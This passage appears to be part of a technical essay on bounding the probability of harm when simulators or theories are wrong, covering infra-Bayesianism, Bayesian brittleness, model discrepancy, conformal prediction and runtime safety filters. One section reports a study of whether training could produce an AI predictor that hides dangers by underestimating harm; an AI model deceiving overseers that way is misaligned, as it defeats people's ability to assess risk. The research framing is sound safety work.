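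A theory can also be nearest because it is good at predicting things unrelated to harm. Suppose two weather theories are both wrong. The first puts the chance of a flood at one in a million per day, and the second puts it at one in 10,000, which is correct. The second is slightly worse at predicting ordinary temperatures, which adds 0.01 per day to its relative entropy. The first theory's error about floods adds only 0.0004 per day to its own. After 1,000 typical days without a flood, the odds favour the first theory by more than 15,000 to 1. Both the cautious theory and the plausible set, at a cutoff suited to two theories, then give a bound of one in a million, even though the list included a theory with the correct flood risk.

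One response is to include every computable theory, with less weight on theories that take longer to write down. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses such a prior for an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when acting on its own looks risky. The paper proves that the agent will not cause any given event with a short description before a mentor does. If the real world is computable, the true theory gets positive weight, so structural error is no longer a problem in principle. But nobody can compute this prior exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work. A practical version has to drop or simplify theories, and the true one may be among them.

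The main follow-up to the guardrail work, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), addresses a different question. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues ask whether training a "Scientist AI" could accidentally produce a predictor that hides dangers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had proposed this system, which would weigh theories by their fit and simplicity instead of pursuing goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a harmful plan would require many coordinated underestimates of harm, that few possible predictors make them, and that training does not reward them. They prove that the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of such predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share.

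They define danger relative to the ideal posterior, though, not the real world, and they leave open whether that posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. A perfectly honest predictor with the two drone theories would report 1%.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that cannot have a complete theory of the world. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no list of theories the agent could compute with can be expected to contain an exact description of the world.

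In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a credal set, which describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. A hypothesis about the drone could be "the chance of harm is at most 5% on every flight, whatever happened before". This is true if the real chance is 3%, or if it varies between 1% and 4% with the weather, although no theory on the list describes the weather. At least one hypothesis has to contain the true distribution, but that distribution doesn't have to be on the list.

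The agent judges a policy under each hypothesis by its worst-case expected loss. Its *regret* under a hypothesis is the amount by which its policy's worst-case expected loss exceeds the lowest that any policy could achieve. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if a suitable agent's regret shrinks to zero under every hypothesis in the class as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. The main learning result is that an agent will learn a countable, learnable class if it minimises its average worst-case loss over a prior that gives every hypothesis positive weight.

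If the truth lies inside a hypothesis, it follows that

real expected loss ≤ best guaranteed loss under that hypothesis + regret.

The agent eventually does about as well as the hypothesis allows it to guarantee, even though its description of the world is incomplete. This improves on the drone example, where Bayesian updating led to a false figure of 1%. But the agent may do much worse than it could with a full description.

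A verifier will have difficulty finding a hypothesis that is both true and informative. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true but puts no bound on harm. "The chance of harm is at most one in a million" would be useful, but 10,000 harmless flights aren't enough to distinguish it from "at most one in 10,000". Infra-Bayesianism replaces the assumption that some theory is exactly right with the assumption that some useful partial description is right. This is much easier to believe, but it can still be wrong about rare harms without anyone noticing.

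The learning results also do not cover many catastrophes, because they require that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an operator must open one of two valves. Under one hypothesis, opening the first valve destroys the plant, and under the other, opening the second does. No policy has low regret under both hypotheses, so a class that contains both is not learnable.

How the agent updates is a further complication. Suppose there are two possible distributions. An alarm sounds with probability 90% under the first and 50% under the second, and a mission without an alarm is always safe. After an alarm, continuing is safe with probability 60% under the first and 20% under the second, while switching to a backup is safe with probability 30% under both.

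| Plan after an alarm | Safety under the first distribution | Safety under the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64% | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% | 60% |
| Switch to backup | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37% | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% | 37% |

Before the mission, continuing is the better plan. If the alarm sounds and the agent conditions each distribution on it, the worst-case chance of safety becomes 20% for continuing and 30% for the alternative, so the agent abandons its plan. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by carrying forward the value of the branches that did not happen, here 0.1 and 0.5. The agent keeps its guarantee of 60% for the mission as a whole. But a verifier who must bound the probability of harm after the alarm has to report 80%, because continuing may be only 20% safe.

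### A working infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. In one test, it chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worse of the two kinds of world. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the arm they currently rated best.

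| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that came from a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. The test is weak evidence about structural error, because the Bayesian agent included the risky worlds among its hypotheses but gave them too little weight. A Bayesian agent with more cautious weights did just as well.

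In another test, the chance of a reward could change at every step within known limits, from 30 to 70% for one arm and from 40 to 80% for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed at least a 40% chance of a reward. It would have done so even if the first arm had yielded more reward a thousand times in a row, since an adversary could have been waiting for it to switch. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the same arm. Their program handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

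### Small changes that reverse the conclusion

Many verifiers would accept that their model is wrong but argue that it is close to the truth. Before they see any data, an error of at most e in total variation adds at most e to the model's probability of harm, p. After they observe data D, the limit becomes

p + e/P(D),

where p is now the model's probability of harm given D, and P(D) is the probability that the model gave to the data. The error can move a probability of up to e from "D without harm" to "D with harm", and conditioning divides it by P(D). Detailed data always have a very low probability. Even 100 tosses of a fair coin produce a sequence with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so an extremely small e can make the bound useless.

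Owhadi and colleagues call this extreme sensitivity *brittleness*. They prove that, for most common models and sufficiently precise data, models within any chosen total variation distance of the original can give posterior answers that span the whole range possible under the original model. This holds for any number of data points.

Suppose, for example, that 999 theories put the chance of harm at 0.1% and one puts it at 90%, all with equal weight. A sensor reading then falls in a narrow interval to which every theory gave a probability of 0.01%. The reading leaves the weights equal, so the average chance of harm stays at about 0.2%. Now suppose each of the 999 safe theories had given this interval a probability a billion times lower. No theory changes by more than 0.0001 in total variation, but the reading now shifts almost all the weight to the dangerous theory, and the average chance of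 harm rises to about 90%. Lowering the dangerous theory's probability for the interval instead could hide a real danger.

One objection is that someone has to design the altered theories after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a worst-case analysis of Bayesian conclusions always looks for the worst model given the data, so this objection would rule out all such analysis. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), the longer paper behind these results, gives the same reply. This is a fair reply to someone who claims a guarantee for every nearby model, but it doesn't show that a model chosen before seeing the data is likely to fail in this way.

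Another objection is that the altered theories are unrealistic because they make the observed data almost impossible. In response, Owhadi and colleagues require every model to give the data a probability within a factor k of a reference value. Their example concerns a quantity between 0 and 1 whose expected average is 0.375. Before any data, the probability that it is at least 0.75 can be at most 50%. After very precise data, the limit is

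1/(1 + 1/k²),

which is 80% for k = 2 and 99% for k = 10. With k = 1, it stays at 50%, but then all models give the data the same probability, so nobody can learn anything from them. If the models may differ from the reference by a factor of 1.1 on each data point, the limit rises to 87% after ten points and 99.99% after fifty. The differences that let data discriminate between models also let small errors accumulate.

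Owhadi and colleagues note limits to these results. They say that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, and that robustness can be measured in ways other than worst-case bounds after the data arrive. One alternative is to measure how much the conclusions vary over all the data that might have arrived. Inference is then robust if model changes are measured by relative entropy. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem does not seem to be mainly due to the Bayesian method and applies more generally.

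Coarser data also help. If the verifier in the sensor example records only that the reading fell in a range that had a 20% probability, an error of 0.0001 can change the chance of harm by at most 0.0005. Jewson lists a related method, the *coarsened posterior*, which conditions on the data being close to what was observed rather than equal to it. Owhadi and colleagues likewise suggest that simpler models may be safer than highly detailed ones when information is limited. But ten independent readings in ranges of 20% have a joint probability of about one in 10 million, so the same error of 0.0001 in the joint model again permits any conclusion.

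## Can measurements of the real system correct the bound?

A verifier with measurements of the real system can estimate how far the simulator is from reality and adjust the bound by that amount. This can work even when nobody knows what is wrong with the equations, but only for conditions like those in which the measurements were made. Bayesian updating over a fixed list of theories, by contrast, cannot correct an error that all the theories share.

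### A term for the simulator's error

Statisticians often add a term called *model discrepancy* to a simulator's output to represent its difference from reality. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), introduced the standard version, which they applied to data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. Each measurement is

measurement = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

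Here x describes the conditions, θ is the simulator's parameters, η is its output, and δ is an unknown function that the statistician estimates together with θ.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) tested the idea on an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes that work is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so it produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of β that result from leaving out δ, with standard deviations in brackets:

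| Measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the true efficiency is nearly seven standard deviations from the estimate. More measurements only make the statistician more certain of a wrong value. That value depends on the range of efforts measured, because friction takes a larger share of the work at greater efforts.

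O'Hagan's other example shows how this can affect a harm bound. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, but the simulator has the wrong formula for the cooling. After 91 measurements that cover the peak, the estimated maximum temperature is 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08, while the real maximum is 12.17. If harm means a temperature above 12, a verifier who treats the estimate as normally distributed will report a probability of harm of about 3%, even though harm is certain.

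### What the discrepancy term repairs

Kennedy and O'Hagan included δ by giving it a *Gaussian process* prior, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar values. Before any measurements, the curve is equally likely to lie above or below zero. For the simple machine, O'Hagan reports that this prior makes the range for β much wider and stops it from getting worse as data accumulate, although the range still misses 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more measurements.

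The efficiency β remains uncertain because data cannot separate it from the discrepancy δ. At an effort of 2, the real machine produces about 1.18 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12 fits this exactly, and so does an efficiency of 0.5 with a discrepancy of +0.18. The discrepancy can offset a change in efficiency at every other effort too, so even unlimited measurements would determine only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy.

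For predictions within the measured range, a verifier needs only the sum. Outside that range, the simulator's part keeps growing in proportion to effort, while the Gaussian process returns to zero because there are no measurements there. With β at 0.565, the simulator predicts 11.3 units of work at an effort of 20, but the real machine produces 6.5. A wide enough prior for δ might include an error that large, but O'Hagan warns that the intervals may still be too narrow.

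Better prior knowledge of δ helps recover the true efficiency. Friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort rises, so O'Hagan required δ to start at zero with zero slope and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan report that they recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this kind. To predict outside the range of the data, the modeller must also know how δ behaves there.

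*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) proves that, for one class of problems, a statistician can learn the true parameters if the discrepancy's total is known over each of several regions, with one region for each parameter. For the simple machine, one region is enough. Over efforts from 0 to 4, the average output is 1.149 and the average discrepancy is −0.151. Subtracting the discrepancy from the output gives 1.300, and dividing by the average effort of 2 gives the true parameter, 0.65. A statistician who wrongly assumed an average discrepancy of zero would get 0.575. But the measurements do not supply the average discrepancy, and someone who knew it would already know a good deal about the friction.

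A modeller may not notice that the term is needed. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends including it when the errors that remain after fitting form a smooth pattern as conditions change, since pure noise would not. O'Hagan points out that even for the simple machine, seeing the curve takes a lot of data.

Extrapolation is especially hard for climate scientists. In *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019) include a term for errors common to all climate models. They explain that no data can determine the size of these errors in the future, and that even estimating it for the past would take an extremely long record because the errors change slowly. Like Huang and colleagues, they therefore have to assume how large the shared error is relative to the spread between models.

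Measurements can still help when we know physically how the present is related to the future. In the Arctic, a model's present temperature is related to its future warming because both depend on sea ice, which reflects sunlight. Sansom and colleagues estimate this relation across models and then apply it to the observed temperature. This lowers the projected temperature by more than 2°C in some regions and reduces the uncertainty about the warming by up to 30%. The correction depends on the relation across models also holding for the real Arctic.

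### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts an interval around a forecast without a model of the simulator's error. It uses the errors the simulator made on past cases. In the usual version, *split* conformal prediction, a verifier who wants 90% coverage proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the real cases into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Use the training set to fit or correct the forecasting method, then leave the method unchanged.
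3. Forecast each calibration case and record the size of the error.
4. Sort the n errors and find the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
5. Use that error as the margin on either side of every new forecast.

With 99 calibration cases, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The method requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument does not depend on the simulator's equations. A bad simulator has large errors on the calibration cases, which make the interval wide.

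To compute a harm bound, the verifier can ignore errors in the safe direction. Suppose a flood forecast is 4 metres, the wall is 5 metres high, and in 99 past floods the river never rose as much as a metre above the forecast. The chance that a new flood exceeds its forecast by more than any of those 99 did is one in 100. This 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the verifier might have collected, some of which would contain only small errors by chance. For 95% confidence with the set actually collected, the formula for harmless runs gives an upper limit of 3% on that chance.

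The coverage is also an average over cases. If one flood in ten is extreme, intervals with 90% coverage could be right for every ordinary flood and wrong for every extreme one. A verifier could calibrate on extreme floods alone, but would have far fewer floods to work with.

Intervals with very small miss rates require a lot of calibration data. For a miss rate of one in a million, the formula uses the error in position 0.999999 × (n + 1). With fewer than 999,999 calibration cases, no such position exists, and the only valid interval is unlimited.

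### Conformal intervals for the climate

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Climate Projections with Conformal Ensembles*, Harris and Sriver (2024) applied the method to monthly maps of temperature and rainfall. They trained a function to predict the observed map from the maps of many climate models, then calibrated it on recent months. They added its past errors to each new prediction to form an ensemble whose spread comes from measured errors rather than disagreement between models.

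Nobody can yet check such intervals for 2090, so Harris and Sriver treated each climate model in turn as the real world. They trained on its simulated observations from 1940 to mid-2007, calibrated on those from then to March 2024, and tested on the rest of the century under a middle emissions scenario. They tried six ways of combining the models and three ways of ranking the errors, with a target of 90% coverage.

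| Data | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, the same throughout | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Average monthly temperature | 87.0% | 97.7% |
| Maximum monthly temperature | 83.1% | 97.5% |
| Monthly rainfall | 90.1% | 94.9% |

The climate violates exchangeability because it warms, although the noise satisfies it. Most of the results are still close to the target or above it. Coverage was lowest with the simplest ranking, by the largest error anywhere on the map, and it fell further towards the end of the century. Coverage was much more stable with a ranking that also accounts for the typical pattern of errors.

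These results are encouraging for a 75-year period, but one of the models took the place of the real climate, so the tests leave out errors that all the models share. The real climate could drift away from all of them in a way the tests didn't include. The calibration period also has only about 200 months, so at best it could support a miss rate of about one in 200.

### Correcting a simulated harm rate with real trials

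A verifier often wants the overall probability of harm and not an interval for each case. Real trials give an honest estimate of it but are expensive, while simulated trials are cheap but may be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them. The verifier simulates N cases, then picks n more at random from the same distribution and runs each of these both in the simulator and in reality. Let f be 1 if the simulated case ends in harm and 0 if not, and let y be the same for the real case. The estimate is

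(average of f over the N cases) + (average of y − f over the n cases).

The first average estimates p_sim. The second estimates p_real − p_sim, which is Δ, the gap that more simulation cannot reduce. On average, the sum is therefore

p_sim + (p_real − p_sim) = p_real,

however bad the simulator is. Its quality affects only the width of the interval, because the variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

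Large N makes the first term negligible. The second is small when the simulation and reality usually agree on the same case.

Suppose a robot arm drops objects in 20% of cases, and the verifier has 100 real trials and 10,000 simulated ones. One simulator gives a rate of 15% because it misses a drop in 8% of all cases and predicts one that doesn't happen in 3%. Another simulator decides whether to predict a drop by tossing a coin.

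| Method | Cases in which simulation and reality differ | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials only | | 20% | 4.0 points |
| Perfect simulator | 0% | 20% | 0.4 points |
| Simulator with a rate of 15% | 11% | 20% | 3.3 points |
| Coin toss | 50% | 20% | 6.4 points |

The fairly good simulator narrows the interval by less than a fifth, about as much as 47 extra real trials would. The coin toss makes the interval wider than it would be without a simulator. To avoid this, the verifier can multiply f by a weight λ in both averages. The estimate stays unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, and setting λ to zero leaves only the real trials.

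With the best weight and a very large N, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance from the real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. Halving the number of real trials needed for a given variance requires a correlation of 0.71, and reducing it a hundredfold requires 0.995. In the example, the correlation is 0.63, so 100 real trials combined with the simulation give the same variance as about 166 real trials alone.

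The method helps much less when harm is rare. The simulator described earlier gives harm a probability of one in ten million when the real figure is one in a thousand. In 100 paired trials, there is a 90% chance that no harm occurs in either the simulator or the real system. The correction is then zero, so the estimate stays close to zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error close to zero as well. A verifier who reported the resulting interval would badly understate the probability of harm.

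A sound bound has to allow for harms that the simulator misses and that happened not to occur in the paired trials. By the formula for harmless runs, the probability of such harms could still be as high as 3/n, so the bound is about p_sim + 3/n. Real trials alone would have given a bound of 3/n.

The paired cases must also be a random sample of those that the bound is about, unlike the top-ranked genetic circuits that Flynn re-scored.

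### How the gap varies between scenarios

An average error can be small even when the simulator fails badly in a few conditions. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) estimates the whole distribution of the gap between the simulator and the real system across *scenarios*, such as operating conditions for a machine or questions in a survey. The method treats the simulator as a black box.

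One method compares simulated outcomes with a limited number of real ones in each of m scenarios. The real outcomes leave the true probabilities uncertain, so the method computes a confidence set for those probabilities and takes the largest gap between simulation and reality that any member of the set would imply. It then takes a high percentile of these pessimistic gaps across the m scenarios.

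Some of the confidence sets will miss the truth, so they move the percentile up to compensate. If the sets have an average coverage of 87%, then about 87% of the scenarios with the largest true gaps have a pessimistic gap at least as large. To limit the 90th percentile of the true gaps, they therefore use the pessimistic gap at percentile

0.87 × 90 + 13 = 91.3.

The theorem adds a correction for the limited number of scenarios. The method assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that a new scenario also comes from that distribution.

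The main test used language models as substitutes for survey respondents. Lin and colleagues took 235 questions from the World Values Survey and compared 200 simulated answers to each with the answers of up to 500 people. Of four models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o had the most stable gap between simulated and human answers, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had much larger gaps on their worst questions. Every model beat random answers on more than 80% of the questions but failed on some of the rest. A simple method that copied people's answers to similar questions also did well on most questions. Lin and colleagues then checked the limits against the full set of more than 90,000 respondents. The limits were far too high with 50 people per question but fairly close with 500 or more.

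The calculation for survey forecasts also applies to the gap between the simulated and real probabilities of harm. Suppose it shows that the gap is at most 2 percentage points in at least 95% of scenarios, before the correction for limited data. With 235 scenarios and 95% confidence, that correction is about 10.5 percentage points, so the verifier can claim the 2-point limit for only 84.5% of scenarios. In the other 15.5%, harm might be certain. The bound for a randomly chosen scenario is therefore the simulated probability plus 2 points for the gap and 15.5 points for the scenarios where the gap has no limit. One part of the correction shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of scenarios, and reducing that part to one percentage point would take about 24,000 scenarios.

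The method also needs more than one real outcome per scenario. Suppose a verifier tests a machine once in each of many conditions and it fails half the time. The machine may have a 50% chance of failing in every condition, or it may always fail in half of them and never in the others. Both possibilities produce the same records, so only repeated tests of the same condition can distinguish them, and many real situations never repeat.

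### Correcting the filter while the system runs

A verifier can also measure the simulator's error during operation and become more cautious when the error grows. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes such a method for a *safety filter*, a program that replaces a robot's chosen action when that action looks dangerous. The robots use a learned world model that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how each action will change it. A second learned function, the *safety value*, uses the latent state to estimate whether the robot can still avoid failure.

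At every step, the filter measures the error as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one it infers from the new images. The filter uses recent errors to choose a radius around the next prediction, searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value, and hands control to a backup policy if this value is too low. When the world model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes.

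The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a form of conformal prediction. Cao and Bansal aim for the error to exceed the radius, which counts as a miss, on 20% of steps. After each miss, the method lowers its permitted miss rate by 4 percentage points, which makes the next radius larger. After any other step, it raises the rate by 1 point. The changes balance when one step in five is a miss. Over T steps, the share of misses is within 17/T of 20% whatever the data, even if conditions change, provided nothing caps the radius.

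Cao and Bansal limit how far from the prediction the search can go, because too wide a search would include states that cannot occur. They set this limit by conformal prediction on complete recordings, so the final guarantee again holds only if a new run is exchangeable with those recordings.

In the first simulation, a car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. One rival filter relied on disagreement within an ensemble, which was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle. Another checked whether the safety value agreed with its training target. The two agreed because both came from the same wrong world model, and the car crashed again. The new filter relied on prediction error, which rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and it steered the car away in time.

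In the hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, a total of 480 runs. In ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and the one based on ensemble disagreement still prevented many, while the other two prevented few. When the world model received images that were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

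The ensemble filter did better in a separate simulation, where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures, but it often stopped the arm from finishing the task. The new filter let the arm finish more often.

These results support measuring error directly, but the guarantee behind them is weak. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not the probability of harm. With the settings of the hardware test and a ten-second run, it allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 56% of the steps, and this limit holds with a probability of only 75%. Cao and Bansal state that their filter reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. They also note that the filter's interventions can break exchangeability, since the calibration recordings may contain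 no recoveries.

### What a monitor can detect in time

Monitoring shortens the period over which the simulator has to be accurate. In the fish pond, where the forecasts had failed by week eight, a keeper who counts the fish every week can restart the simulator from each new count. If the keeper needs two weeks to restock the pond, only the two-week forecast matters, and its error is at most 0.025. If restocking takes four weeks, the limit on the error is 0.425, and the weekly counts may not help.

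Measurements must reveal the error while the backup can still prevent harm. For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from an obstacle, on ice that its simulator doesn't include. The simulator predicts that the car will stop within 25 metres. After half a second of braking, the car should have slowed to 16 metres per second but is still doing 19.5, so any monitor would detect the error. But stopping on this ice takes 200 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at almost 17 metres per second. The same monitor would have prevented the crash if the wheels had slipped in a bend half a kilometre earlier.

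Slow drift gives a monitor the most time to detect a problem before harm begins. A sudden event, such as a valve that opens by itself, may produce no prediction error until the harm has begun. Some errors produce no signal because the sensors don't record the hazard or the learned state leaves it out. A small error in one crucial quantity can also go unnoticed among ordinary errors in a thousand others. Cao and Bansal measure distance over the whole latent state, so their measure doesn't single out the parts that matter for safety.

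The backup also has to work when the simulator is wrong, and it may not if engineers designed it with the same simulator. In Cao and Bansal's method, the backup policy learned entirely from the world model's predictions, but it still helped in their tests.

A monitor can nevertheless reduce the number of real trials needed, because engineers can cause faults on purpose. Suppose 3,000 ordinary missions pass without a dangerous fault, and the monitor and backup then safely handle all 300 deliberate faults. At 95% confidence for each figure, faults occur in at most one mission in 1,000, and at most one fault in 100 leads to harm. Multiplying these rates gives a bound of one in 100,000 per mission after 3,300 trials. Ordinary missions alone would need about 300,000 trials to reach the same bound. This assumes that the deliberate faults are at least as hard to handle as the real ones and that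 harm has no other cause.

### Harms without trials, and new policies

If the acceptable risk is as low as one in a million, the verifier can rarely run enough real trials to certify it. For some harms, such as a reactor meltdown or the release of a dangerous virus, even one trial would be unacceptable. Engineers can test components separately and correct the simulator of each, but these tests do not measure errors in how the simulation models interactions between components, such as the effect of a shared power supply.

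A new policy creates a different problem because it changes which situations the system encounters. Suppose a conformal interval misses 10% of the time under the old policy, and no kind of situation is more than M times as common under the new one. The new miss rate is then at most M × 10%, or 30% if M is 3. If a kind of situation occurs under the new policy that never occurred under the old one, M is infinite and the old calibration puts no limit on the new miss rate. Retraining an AI system can have this effect even if its task stays the same.

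The verifier can collect new calibration cases under the new policy, starting where a mistake would do little damage. But if the developers then use those cases to improve the policy, the cases no longer come from the policy that will operate.

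## What can be claimed when the error may be one nobody has listed?

Credal sets, Bayesian updating and measurements deal with errors that someone has described, bounded or observed. A safety argument can also contain a mistake that nobody has thought of, such as a missing hazard, a wrong theory or a bug in the program that counted the harmful runs. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) allows for all such mistakes together by asking how likely the argument is to be wrong.

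### The chance that the argument is wrong

Write X for harm and A for "the argument is correct". A calculated risk is really P(X | A), the probability of harm if the argument behind it is correct. A decision-maker needs P(X):

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

For example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, then

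P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.9999 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or about 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the reported figure, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the calculation inside the argument would change almost nothing. The correction matters much less for common events. If the report had given a probability of 10%, the same chance of a flaw could change it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

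A bound on harm computed from a simulation ensemble assumes that the simulator's equations are correct. Under that assumption, a million runs without harm give a 95% upper confidence limit of 3 in a million on the probability of harm. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the equations are seriously wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance of harm if they are, that possibility adds 10 in a million.

To help estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory and the model only have to be accurate enough for the purpose. Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory omitted heating by radioactive decay, which was then unknown. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead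 of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A calculation error destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999, when one program supplied imperial units to another that expected metric ones. Even with 99.9% confidence in each of the three parts, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 0.3%.

### How often arguments fail

Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate from a statistical model that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations.

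These analogies are loose, because most of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which rarely reverse a conclusion, and some retractions are for fraud. Nobody has measured how often arguments about catastrophes fail. But the figures make it very hard to believe that the chance of a flaw is near one in a billion.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, physicists considered whether it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into another form of matter. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument took about 30 steps, so if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the argument contained a flaw.

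The safety case turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival is. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The corrected limit was lower than the original, which illustrates that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The formula needs P(X | not A) to account for that possibility.

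Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss for the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster, P(X), must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought anyone relying on a figure that low should have to argue for it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the main study of black-hole risk at CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No one could be confident enough in an argument to justify using that number as the overall risk.

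Mangano's study was nevertheless stronger than a single calculation, because a disaster would require three arguments to fail. First, any black holes would quickly decay. Second, any that didn't decay should keep their electric charge, and they would have to lose it to be dangerous when natural ones are not. Third, if they did lose it, either they would grow too slowly to matter or natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three, the chance of all three failing is at least 1 in 1,000. A shared error limits the benefit of adding climate models in much the same way.

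### Conservative claims about software

Software engineers have a related method for programs such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is confident to degree 1 − x that the program fails on at most a share y of the occasions when the reactor needs it. The expert says nothing else. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly y if the claim is true, and the program always fails if the claim is false. The probability of failure on the next occasion is therefore at most

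(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

This is the argument-error formula with harm assumed to be certain whenever the argument is wrong. The bound cannot be lower than the doubt x, which is its value when the claimed reliability is perfect (y = 0).

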